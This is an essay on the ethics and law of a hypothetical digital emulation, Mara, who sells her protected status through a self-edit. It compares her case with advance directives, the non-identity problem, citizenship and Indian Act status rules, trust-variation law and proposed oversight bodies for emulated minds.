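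The experiment does not show what AI systems want. The instructions were to list fundamental rights, obligations and red lines, so the drafts naturally treated self-modification as a right. The secretary also had to fit everything into at most twenty short points, and some of the models were small even by the standards of early 2026. A stronger model might give a good answer if asked directly about consent after a rewrite. The omission is better evidence about human law, which supplied most of the legal ideas in these drafts but apparently none on this question.

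The question creates a dilemma for Mara's employer. If her successor is the same person as Mara, then Mara has bound only herself, as people do when they take out a mortgage. If the successor is someone else, Mara has given away another person's status. The answer may also be a matter of degree. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that an earlier decision loses authority as the psychological connection between the earlier and later self weakens.

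### If the successor is still Mara

Medicine already lets people make decisions for a later self who may disagree. In an advance directive, a competent patient records how doctors should treat her if she becomes unable to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term "precedent autonomy" for carrying out a decision that the patient made earlier in anticipation of her present circumstances.

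Such directives are hardest to follow when the later patient is content. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin whom Sneddon criticised) discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted much the same picture again and again, enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches and seemed extremely happy. Dworkin imagined that she had once signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He thought doctors should follow it, because her convictions about how her whole life should go mattered more than her current pleasures.

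Dworkin's argument depends on Margo still being the person who signed. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he holds that personal identity survives even the most serious dementia. He concedes that if it does not, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions about the rights of people with dementia.

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that if a patient can still enjoy and take part in her life, doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten her death. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that the duty to protect people living with disabilities limits what a directive can require. The disagreement depends partly on whether respecting a patient's autonomy includes honouring desires she no longer has, a question that *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* raises.

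Mara's employer would side with Dworkin but would gain little even if Dworkin were right. Doctors follow an advance directive only when the patient lacks capacity. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a patient who still has capacity can withdraw her advance decision at any time. Mara's successor can understand an offer, reason about it and refuse, so a court that treated Mara's consent as an advance directive would have to let the successor cancel it. A deeper edit could remove the successor's capacity, but a directive only governs how doctors treat a patient and does not make her their property.

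Dworkin also defended directives because they let people live by their deepest convictions. Mara's contract might express such a conviction if she wanted the fee for her sister's medical care, but probably not if she wanted it for a bigger apartment.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example that seems more helpful to the employer. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to consent. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and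 that he no longer exists.

If the wife is right to refuse, an early commitment can sometimes override a later self's objections. But she keeps the promise for the young man's sake, whereas Mara's employer would enforce her contract for his own. The Russian also gives away only land, and he can still own other property and go to court. If the middle-aged man is someone else, as the young man believes, then the young man has given away another person's inheritance. The employer faces the same problem if he dismisses the protests of Mara's successor on the grounds that the successor is a different person.

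Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement, known as a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which they instruct doctors to treat them during a future episode of severe illness even if they refuse at the time. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, explain why this can be rational. Someone who knows that mania will almost certainly do her enormous damage may prefer to let people she trusts enforce treatment, even though it will be traumatic.

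Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, used a survey sent to 20,134 people on a British charity's mailing list. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought self-binding directives were a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 were against. The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Of these, 411 of the 463 supporters said that illness distorted their thinking, and 26 of the 65 opponents said that their thinking when unwell was valid.

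The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list completed it, some of them carers, and the question began by saying that some people think the idea is good. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the results do not show what they would say during an episode. Still, many people who had been through such episodes said they wanted their well self to have the final say.

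A self-binding directive protects a person who will recover and can then rewrite it. Mara's contract provides for no recovery, and her employer profits if she never returns to her earlier state. The precedent therefore supports a different document instead, an instruction from Mara to restore her from a saved state after a year, even if her successor objects. If the successor is still Mara, restoring her would resemble treating a patient during an episode of illness. But the successor could say, like the 26 opponents in the survey, that her present thinking is valid, and her case would be stronger than theirs because she is not ill.

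### If the successor is someone else

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because they are born free and only they may dispose of their freedom. Their father may agree to terms for their preservation and welfare until they are old enough to decide, but he may not give them away irrevocably and without conditions. Rousseau was attacking Grotius's claim that a whole people could enslave itself to a king. He replied that even if one generation agreed, the next would have to be free to accept or reject the arrangement.

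On this view, if Mara's successor is another person, Mara has at most a parent's authority over her. Parents shape their children's characters, so this authority might extend to making a successor who is slow to get bored, but it would not extend to making her the employer's property. Virginia's voluntary enslavement law broke Rousseau's rule by enslaving the children a woman had after she gave up her freedom.

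The successor's memory of agreeing does not prove that she agreed, though the employer might point out that a child would have no such memory. If she is a different person from the signer, she remembers someone else's signature. A copy could remember the pen, the room and the fee in perfect detail without ever having agreed to anything.

His better reply is that the children in Rousseau's argument would exist whether or not their father gave away their freedom, so losing it leaves them worse off. But Mara's successor exists only because Mara accepted the offer, so if the successor's life is worth living, it is hard to say how the contract has harmed her.

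### A child made to be a slave

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the human version of this problem in 1982. In a society where slavery is legal, a slaveholder offers $50,000 to a couple who had not planned to have children if they produce a child who will be his slave. They want a yacht, so they accept. The child's life is hard but worth living, and the child would never have existed without the contract.

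Parfit called the general difficulty the non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby now, although she could give a child a better start if she waited. But a different egg and sperm would then produce a different child, so the child she has now cannot say that he would have been better off if she had waited.

Some philosophers accept that nobody is wronged in such cases. David Boonin defends this conclusion at length, though he agrees that most people find it hard to believe. Parfit looked for a principle that compares outcomes instead of individuals. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. This principle would condemn an employer who ordered ten unprotected successors when he could have ordered ten protected ones, but it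 would not apply to an employer who would otherwise have ordered none.

Kavka proposed two grounds for condemning the couple. He thought it usually wrong to create a "restricted life", one that seriously lacks something that generally makes human lives worth living. He also adapted Kant's principle to forbid treating the creation of a rational being merely as a means. The couple wanted a yacht, which is a poor reason to create a slave, and wanting to save a filing clerk's wages may be no better.

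James Woodward argued in 1986, as Bales does about willing servants, that an act can wrong someone without leaving him worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life but still wronged him. Parfit replied to such arguments that people who are glad to be alive may waive any complaint about the act that created them. Mara's successor might well do so, but because her employer designed her contentment, her waiver would be weak evidence that he had respected her rights.

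Seana Shiffrin (1999) questioned whether giving someone a benefit makes up for harming them without consent. She imagined a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane onto an island whose inhabitants he cannot otherwise reach. One bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be better off with the gold, but nobody asked him, and Shiffrin thinks the rich man owes him compensation. Critics object that her argument makes all parents liable to some extent, since every life includes harms that the child did not agree to. Many people would find it easier to accept such liability for an employer who creates a worker for profit.

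The legislature need not settle this debate to protect Mara's successor. Under Kavka's contract, the couple create a child and the slaveholder then keeps that child as a slave. These are separate acts, and the non-identity problem affects only the complaint about the first. Once the child exists, the slaveholder can free him at any time and makes him worse off by not doing so. Similarly, once Mara's successor exists, withholding protected status makes her worse off. The employer may say that he would never have created her on those terms, but this does not remove his obligation to her, just as a father who had a son only to help on the farm still has to send him to school.

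Courts have faced the comparison with non-existence in wrongful-life claims, in which a disabled child typically sues a doctor whose mistake deprived the parents of the chance to avoid the birth. In *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), the English Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a girl whose mother had caught rubella during pregnancy. The judges thought no court could measure the difference between a disabled life and no life. Most American states also reject such claims. California allows a partial claim, and in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982) its supreme court let a deaf girl recover the extra costs of her deafness, but no damages for having been born.

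In the Illinois case *Zepeda v. Zepeda* (1963), a boy sued his father for causing him to be born illegitimate, so the injury he claimed was a legal status. The father was already married when he promised to marry the boy's mother. The appeals court agreed that the father had wronged his son but refused to award damages. It feared claims from everyone born into poverty or into a mistreated race, and it left the problem to the legislature.

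The law later helped illegitimate children by changing their status. From 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a series of laws that disadvantaged them, and in 1972 it said that penalising a child for the parents' conduct was unjust. A court could likewise help Mara's successor by recognising her protected status, without having to put a price on her existence.

### When a parent gives up citizenship

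American law protects a child's existing citizenship when a parent gives up their own. Marie Elg, born in Brooklyn to Swedish immigrants, moved to Sweden as a small child, and her father later gave up his American citizenship. She returned to the United States after turning twenty-one, and the government eventually threatened to deport her. In *Perkins v. Elg* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court held that she was still a citizen, because her parents' choices could not take away the citizenship she had held from birth.

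Under section 8 of India's Citizenship Act 1955, when an adult renounces Indian citizenship, their minor children lose it too, but each child can resume it by making a declaration within a year of reaching adulthood. In 2024 India's Supreme Court read this right narrowly. It rejected a young man's request to resume citizenship on the basis that his parents had been Indian until they became Singaporeans shortly before his birth. The court refused because his parents had lost their citizenship automatically, without a declaration of renunciation, and he had never been an Indian citizen himself.

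Both countries treat children who exist when a parent gives up citizenship differently from children born later. A child born abroad after both parents have renounced usually has no claim. For emulations, the result would depend on when the technician made the copy. A copy made an hour before Mara's edit could rely on *Elg*, but one made an hour after it would be in the same position as the young man in Singapore.

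The right to resume citizenship under Indian law would help edited successors less than it helps children, because a child gains judgement by growing up and Mara's successor would not gain any by waiting.

### Enfranchisement in Canada

In Canada, when a man surrendered his legal status, his family could lose theirs too. Registration under the Indian Act, which still uses that outdated term, gives First Nations people a status that entitles them to certain rights, health benefits, education funding and treaty payments. Under a policy called enfranchisement, which began in 1857, people lost this status and gained the ordinary entitlements of Canadian citizenship. Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2* (2025) describes it as a policy of assimilation. Some men applied to give up their status, but between 1876 and 1920 a man could also lose it against his will by earning a university degree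 or becoming a priest. In either case, his wife and minor children lost their status with him.

Sharon Nicholas's grandfather gave up his Indian status in 1944 to keep his children out of residential schools, according to CFJC Today's *B.C. court gives parliament 10-month deadline to make Indian Act comply* (2025). These were boarding schools meant to assimilate Indigenous children. Status also prevented people from voting and owning some kinds of property. The Canadian Press (2025) reported that plaintiffs in a class action on behalf of affected families call it "misleading" to describe such choices as voluntary. When Nicholas's grandfather gave up his status, his children lost theirs too, and she spent decades trying to undo the effects.

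Until 1985, a First Nations woman also lost her status if she married a man without it, much as Ethel Mackenzie lost her American citizenship. That year Parliament ended enfranchisement and restored status to many people, but it also limited how far they could pass it on, through a rule called the second-generation cut-off, which Tiedemann (2023) explains in *Bill C-38*. If only one of a person's parents has full status, that person gets a weaker form. It passes to a child only if the child's other parent also has status, so status ends after two generations in a row in which one parent lacks it.

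Parliament amended the rules in 2010 and 2017, mostly because courts had found that they discriminated against women and their descendants. Families with a history of enfranchisement by application had to wait longer. In August 2025 the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled for Nicholas and the other plaintiffs, after the federal government conceded that the law breached Canada's Charter of Rights. Indigenous Services Canada's *Addressing inequities in registration due to individual enfranchisement (Nicholas decision)* explains that the remedy took effect on 13 June 2026, but only for people with a sufficient connection to British Columbia.

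A national remedy depends on Bill S-2, which originally would have restored status to about 3,500 people, according to paNOW's *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act* (2026). The Senate added a rule that would end the cut-off by passing on status whenever either parent has it. The government wants more consultation first. *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation* (Murray, 2026) reports that the minister promised to push for separate legislation on the cut-off by the end of 2026. On 22 October, government members of a House of Commons committee voted against moving the bill to detailed review, according to the campaigners' statement *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (UBCIC, 2026).

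The comparison with emulations has limits, because much of the injustice came from a government that wanted First Nations to disappear as separate peoples, and from the penalties it attached to status. Even a fair system might let some losses pass to descendants. But Nicholas's grandfather seems to have acted out of concern for his children, and his decision still deprived his descendants of something they valued. Mara's successor would care much less about the future when she decided whether to make copies.

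Bill S-2 also contains a better way to leave a status. People could ask the government to remove their names from the register, for example to join a Métis community or a Native American tribe that excludes registered members. They would lose the benefits of registration, but Indigenous Services Canada states that they would keep the right to register again and to pass on their entitlement to their descendants. A person could thus stop using the status without taking anything from anyone else.

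### The three versions of Mara's case

In version one, Mara edits herself and leaves a single successor. If the successor is still Mara, she cannot complain that someone edited her without permission. But Mara also agreed to let the employer own her and edit her again. A competent adult can withdraw permission for future treatment, so the successor should be able to reclaim her protected status whenever she asks. If the successor is someone else, Mara has in effect ended her own life and created a new person. Perhaps she was free to do so, but the new person has agreed to nothing and should hold protected status in her own right.

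A court could therefore refuse to enforce the loss of status without deciding whether the successor is Mara, but it would still have to decide that for other purposes. The successor owns the fee and owes Mara's debts only if she is Mara; otherwise both belong to Mara's estate. Restoring Mara from a saved state might count as medical treatment if the successor is Mara, but it would end the life of a person who had not consented if the successor is someone else.

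In version two, the original Mara keeps her status and has a copy edited. The original and the copy cannot be one person once they lead separate lives, but each might be a continuation of the Mara who existed before the copying. If that Mara agreed to the plan knowing that she might wake up as the copy, the copy has some reason to regard the agreement as her own. The copy would also inherit Mara's right to back out, so the employer would have to run her and ask before editing her. If the original agrees only after the copy is made, she is deciding for another mind and will not undergo the edit herself.

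If the copy is a different person from the start, the original Mara is selling someone else's status and keeping the money, like the couple who would sell their child to buy a yacht. No parent may do that. If the copy has run for even an hour before the edit, she already exists, so the employer cannot argue that she owes her existence to the edit. If the technician edits the stored file before running it, he can say that this particular mind would not otherwise exist, but he still has no right to own her once she exists.

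In version three, the edited Mara makes copies of herself. If each copy continues Mara, each inherits her agreement and the power to withdraw it, so any one of them could reclaim protected status without asking the others. If the copies are other people, citizenship law favours the employer, because the copies were made after Mara lost her status. The statute should instead follow Canada's proposed rule on deregistration, so that every copy takes its entitlement from Mara as she was before the edit.

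That rule would be hard to accept if each copy also received a vote, since Mara's successor could create a hundred thousand voters in an afternoon. A divided status would avoid this by letting every copy inherit the protection from being owned or edited without consent, while all of Mara's copies shared a single vote.

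## Who could protect versions that do not yet exist

A rule that every copy of Mara inherits protection from being owned will do little for a contented copy on the employer's machine who never thinks to invoke it. Someone else would have to act for her, preferably before she exists. Protection might come from an earlier version of Mara, a judge, a public official, a paid protection agency or even a lock on the hardware.

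### The earlier self as reviewer

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to it after observing their effects. They give the suggestion only one line in a list of safeguards, so a legislature would have to work out the procedure.

Suppose a custodian independent of the employer, such as a court registry, stores a copy of Mara before the edit. For a trial year after the edit, the successor keeps full protected status and nobody may copy her. The custodian then runs the stored copy, who still has Mara's boredom and her plans, and who would mind losses that the successor does not. The copy reads the year's records, talks to the successor and to Mara's sister, and decides whether the loss of status may go ahead.

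The law would have to choose which saved version of Mara reviews an edit. A version stored just before the edit that removes her legal status may already carry the earlier edit that made her agreeable, and she might approve out of politeness. The choice matters more when there are many small edits. Suppose each edit moves Mara's character one unit in the same direction, and any version of her will accept a successor up to three units away. If the version from just before each edit reviews it, she sees a change of only one unit and approves, so twenty edits in a row can pass. A version from before the first edit would veto the fourth, because it would take Mara's character more than three units from her own.

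But earlier saved states also object to ordinary growth. Few forty-year-olds would give their nineteen-year-old self a veto over their marriage or religion. A reasonable compromise is to use the latest state from before the first edit that the employer proposed or paid for, which doesn't disturb the changes Mara made for her own reasons.

An employer who has kept a copy of Mara could test the review on that copy, as he could test his offer, and then present whichever account of the year wins her approval. The custodian should therefore choose the evidence and hold the review only once.

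The reviewer also has her own interests. If approving the edit sends her back into storage, perhaps for good, while vetoing it gives her Mara's hardware and a continued life, she has a strong reason to veto even a harmless edit. The law could remove this conflict by promising her the same future whatever she decides, but then every review adds a person whom somebody has to provide for. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property and, if so, what inactive backups should get. If a backup owns nothing, the reviewer wakes up poor and may be looking for an employer herself.

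A veto also leaves open what happens to the successor. Replacing her with the saved state would kill her if she is a different person from Mara. A technician could instead reverse the edit and leave her memories of the year intact, but she may not want that. Sandberg thinks researchers may have a duty to look after emulations brain-damaged by flawed early scans, and that it may be wrong to switch them off. A capable and contented successor has at least as strong a claim to keep running as they do.

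The veto would therefore work best if it cancelled only the loss of status. The successor would keep her edited mind, her vote and her hardware, and the employer would never gain the power to own her. Bostrom and Shulman seem to mean a stronger veto, since they write of vetoing the modification itself. Either kind of veto fails if nobody stored an earlier state, or if the employer holds the only copy.

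### A judge who consents for the unborn

English courts already make decisions for people who do not yet exist. In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of others, who often include grandchildren not yet born. If all the beneficiaries are competent adults, they can agree to change the terms. An unborn grandchild cannot agree, so the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* lets the High Court approve a change, whoever proposes it, on behalf of "any person unborn", as well as children and adults who lack capacity. Except for certain discretionary interests, the court may approve the change only if it would benefit the person for whom the court is consenting, not just the rest of the family.

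According to a student guide from Oxford University Press, tax-saving schemes carry some risk, and the court asks whether a reasonable adult would accept the bargain. The judge can also ask for better terms. In *Swan & ors v Gibbs & ors* (2020), the court approved changes to two family trusts only after one amendment.

In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* (1968), the Court of Appeal refused to approve a father's plan to move his children's trusts to Jersey, where he had recently moved, which would have saved a great deal of tax. Lord Denning said the court's function was "to protect those who cannot protect themselves." The judges considered the children's education and social life as well as their money, and concluded that uprooting them from England to avoid tax would not benefit them.

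If the law treated protected status in this way, Mara's surrender would not bind any successor until a judge approved it. Mara or her employer would have to apply, and a representative whom neither of them had chosen would argue for the successor. The judge would compare the successor's life with protected status and without it. Both sides of that comparison assume that the successor exists, so the judge would not have to decide whether she owes her existence to the contract.

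Losing the status seems unlikely to benefit the successor. In version two of Mara's case, the original keeps the fee. In version one, the successor might inherit it, but the employer would then own her and probably the money too. The employer could cite *Weston* to argue that contentment is worth more than money, but her contentment comes from the edit, and she could have it and still keep her vote. A judge who applied the test honestly would refuse almost every surrender that affected a successor. A benefit test would therefore make the status nearly inalienable, even if the statute didn't use that word.

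*In Re Remnant* (1970) bears more directly on the range condition. A will took away a beneficiary's interest if he or she practised Roman Catholicism, so someone could lose an inheritance by changing their beliefs. The family asked the court to delete the condition. The judge accepted that deleting it would defeat the dead man's strongly held wish. He considered this serious but not conclusive, and approved the deletion because it benefited everyone concerned. A condition that takes away an emulation's status when her motives change is open to the same complaint, but a judge could not delete it on that ground alone. The 1958 Act does not extend to property that an Act of Parliament has put in trust, and courts have no general power to rewrite a statute, so the legislature would have to give them one.

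A representative is of little use if the test is weak. Hyman Sofer, an Australian, left several family trusts that still held about A$7.5 million in 2023. The trustee wanted to wind them up at once and pay everything to Sofer's adult children and grandchildren, leaving nothing for the minor and unborn beneficiaries. Their representative's lawyer wrote a detailed opinion on the plan's effects and told the court that the plan would not benefit them directly and would end any chance of their receiving money from the trusts. But the representative did not oppose the plan, because he doubted he had any legal ground to do so.

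Matthews (2024) approved the plan in *SwissIndependent Trustees SA v Robert Sofer & Ors*, but not under the 1958 Act. The trustee already had the power to distribute the money, so he had to ask only whether the trustee had really decided to do so, whether a reasonable trustee could have reached that decision, and whether a conflict of interest had tainted it. The family's stated intention to pass the wealth down also counted in the plan's favour. He said he was giving written reasons for the benefit of the children and the unborn, who might one day want to know why the court had let the trustee end their interests.

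Mara's employer would much prefer this test. He would argue that the status is Mara's to dispose of and that the court need only check whether her decision was reasonable. He might still lose because of the conflict of interest, since Mara is deciding for her successor and he is paying her to decide one way.

Whichever test applies, a court acts only when somebody brings it a case. An employer who skipped the application would break the law, but a judge would not hear of it unless someone reported him, and the successor probably would not report him.

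### A public office for future people

A public office can look for cases itself. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* makes the Commissioner a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The Commissioner may review whether a public body is taking proper account of the long term, require information from it, and publish recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to or decides on another course. It must publish its response, with reasons if it declines.

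Commissioners have used this review power only twice, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, carried out both reviews, one of how public bodies buy goods and services and one of the Welsh Government's own record. She published the review of the government in December 2022, and the Welsh Government (2023) replied five weeks later. Her successor, Derek Walker, told the committee that the review power is his strongest, but still not a strong one. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act.

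Money is part of the problem. The Welsh Government funds Walker's office, reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules has stopped him from saving up for one. The committee wanted the Welsh Parliament to take over his appointment and funding, and recommended letting him start legal challenges. Several public bodies preferred the present approach because they thought stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking.

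Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously in 2007 to create a stronger office, the Commissioner for Future Generations. Its first holder, Sándor Fülöp, started work in 2008 with a staff of 35, including 19 lawyers. Tóth Ambrusné (2010) describes his powers in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*. Anyone could complain to him, and he could also open a case himself. His staff could enter premises and read documents without a court's permission. He could ask for an official decision to be suspended if it looked illegal and might irreversibly harm the environment. He could also tell a private company to stop a harmful activity and go to court if its answer was unsatisfactory.

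In its first year and a half, the office received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and finished 97. It issued 37 formal statements and found wrongdoing in 26 cases. Some statements worked, such as one that led a Budapest district to drop a plan for denser building beside a crowded motorway. But when Fülöp objected to a power plant near a World Heritage wine region, the supervising authority rejected his recommendations and a court sided with the authority. Tóth Ambrusné calls the office's record promising despite the backlog, perhaps because she worked there.

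The office lost its independence in 2012, when a reform merged Hungary's specialised ombudsmen into one institution and made Fülöp a deputy with weaker powers. AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, the merged institution's own account, records that he resigned that year. Israel's commissioner, who could delay legislation, lasted only one term. Witnesses told the Welsh committee that the post's considerable powers had led to its abolition.

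An officer for emulations would need something like Fülöp's powers, because Mara's employer is a private company and an edit can do irreversible harm. The officer could act on a complaint or a suspicious record, and could ask a court to suspend an edit that appeared unlawful. Suspension would work only if technicians had to register edits in advance, since an edit that takes a few seconds would be finished before anyone could stop it. A backlog like Hungary's would be a serious problem, though one investigation could cover many copies of the same successor.

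The hardest problem is political. Future generations cannot vote to support the office that protects them, but current voters have a reason to do so because those generations will include their grandchildren. Edited successors without votes might have few supporters in parliament, and employers would have a direct interest in weakening an office that protected them.

### Protectors who compete for customers

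Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, has a different reason to distrust such offices. He writes about emulations in general, which he calls sims, and starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. Each condition is a matter of degree. Before the edit, Mara owns her hardware and can take her work elsewhere. Afterwards, only her employer can supply the computing time that keeps her successor alive, and nothing obliges him to do so.

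Chomanski tests whether anyone may create such a person by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child for a man named Balthasar. The child will have an implant that lets Balthasar alter its personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks accepting would be permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world reliably did what justice requires, but wrong if everyone were cruel. In the real world, the answer depends on what other people are likely to do with such power. He includes the people who enforce the rules, since an inspector may be as selfish or ignorant as the scientist she inspects.

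Chomanski therefore doubts three familiar kinds of oversight. Interest groups could capture a scheme for licensing the creators of emulations, especially if licences brought money or prestige. He thinks child-protection services have a poor record, because several studies found that mandatory reporting and investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, think that digital minds may need something like those services. Chomanski also finds little solid evidence that the review boards that approve medical research protect its participants.

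Chomanski's alternative relies on competition. Emulations with incomes would pay agencies to protect them and could switch if the service was poor. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each would be a potential customer. Emulations could also choose their citizenship freely, so countries would compete to protect them in return for their taxes. Chomanski presents this as a sketch. He also tests it less strictly than the institutions he criticises, because he judges those by their actual results and nobody has yet tried his agencies.

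The scheme might suit Mara before the edit, but it suits her successor much less well, since the successor may have no income if her owner also owns what she earns. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could arrange protection before their brains are scanned. Mara could similarly spend part of her fee on a policy for her successor. But if the successor has no legal capacity, she cannot sue an agency that takes the money and does nothing, or switch to a better one.

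Even if the law let the successor keep her income and capacity, she might not care enough about next year to renew the policy, or might sell it back for a small sum. Competition disciplines an agency only if its customers are willing to leave. If her policy is worth $500 a year and the employer offers $5,000 for lenient inspections, the agency can take both payments without much fear of losing her. Free choice of citizenship has the same weakness, because she has to want to leave. The employer also has to let her data leave his machine, and some countries might prefer his taxes to hers.

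Chomanski acknowledges that his market would not work for emulated animals, because they cannot make contracts. He proposes letting outsiders sue on an animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. This suits the edited successor better than his agencies do, because it does not require her to pay, sign or want anything. A former colleague of Mara's, or a law firm looking for business, could bring the case. The judge would decide whether the employer had broken a duty to the successor, and could order him to pay damages or to stop.

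But such a suit needs a duty to enforce. If the successor is legally software, the employer has wronged nobody. Chomanski also admits that people who profit from finding abuse have a financial interest in its happening. He suggests that companies insuring the creators of emulations might limit this problem, and he worries that countries might compete to define abuse as narrowly as possible. A law firm might also accept a modest payment to drop the case, leaving the successor where she was. Courts could reduce this risk by reviewing settlements before approving them, as they often do for children.

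### Hardware that belongs to the emulation

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which Chomanski quotes, Sandberg proposes a more physical kind of protection. He points out that anyone with access to the computer running an emulation can erase or alter her, or copy her without her knowledge. He recommends strict privacy for emulations and legal protection or ownership of their hardware, which he regards as in a sense their bodies. He adds that encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware might help.

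Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. If Mara's parameters are encrypted and she holds the key, a thief who copies the file cannot run it. Some methods let a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, though much more slowly, so she could rent a machine from a company that could not read her mind. Tamper-resistant hardware destroys its keys or stops working if someone opens it.

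These measures would protect Mara from a hacker or a dishonest hosting company, but not her successor from Mara, who can unlock her own parameters and let the technician in. The employer can make that a condition of the fee, and the hardware cannot distinguish a wise edit from a foolish one. Once the edit has ended her protected status, the machine and its keys pass to the employer, and the encryption then keeps out anyone who wants to check on the successor.

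Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to inspect a computer without exposing private information. A digital mind with full access could examine the computer, report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memory of everything else. If the inspector's source code were public, all sides could check how it worked. Bostrom and Shulman think society will have to monitor privately owned computers that can run digital minds, but they also expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide.

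Splitting the key would let the lock restrain Mara as well. The hardware might accept a change to her basic motives only if both she and an independent representative entered their parts of the key. She could still learn, argue and fall in love, since none of that requires a technician. But the protection would then depend on the representative, who might be careless or open to bribery, so Chomanski's objection would return. If the representative disappeared, Mara could also be left unable to repair a fault in her own memory.

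### What a representative could ask for

Whoever speaks for Mara's successor could ask for a minimum legal status that every edited successor holds from the start. Besides the protection from being owned or edited without consent, it would include a ban on copying or deleting her without consent and a representative who could go to court on her behalf. This option interferes least with Mara, who could still have the edit and accept a fee for it. It also gives Chomanski's outside claimants a duty they could enforce. The successor should not be able to give up this status, since she might sell it for very little.

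A right to restoration would take more preparation. A custodian would have to keep a state saved before the employer's first edit, and the employer should set aside money to run it, in case he is later bankrupt or unwilling. The saved state would also need protection from theft, since a thief who ran it would have captured a person. Bostrom and Shulman call such piracy tantamount to kidnapping. They also propose keeping the states of some early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, once it is safe. Mara's saved state could likewise be kept for decades until someone was willing to run it.

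The successor might object to both requests, telling the court that she is happy and wants the representative to leave her alone. The representative could still insist on the minimum standing, because it takes nothing from her and she need never use it. But if restoration means changing her mind back, her refusal should decide the matter, as long as she can understand the question and answer it. The custodian could then run the saved state alongside her, which would bring back Mara's old motives without taking anything from the successor.

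Finally, the representative could ask a court to bar the edit. Bostrom and Shulman's safeguards include restrictions on some kinds of mental modification. A bar is easiest to defend when the edit would leave the successor able to suffer but unable to refuse anything, because a right to refuse would then be useless to her. It is harder to defend for Mara's edit, which leaves her successor able to reason and refuse. For an edit like hers, a court could order a delay until a custodian had stored her saved state and the employer had accepted the minimum standing.
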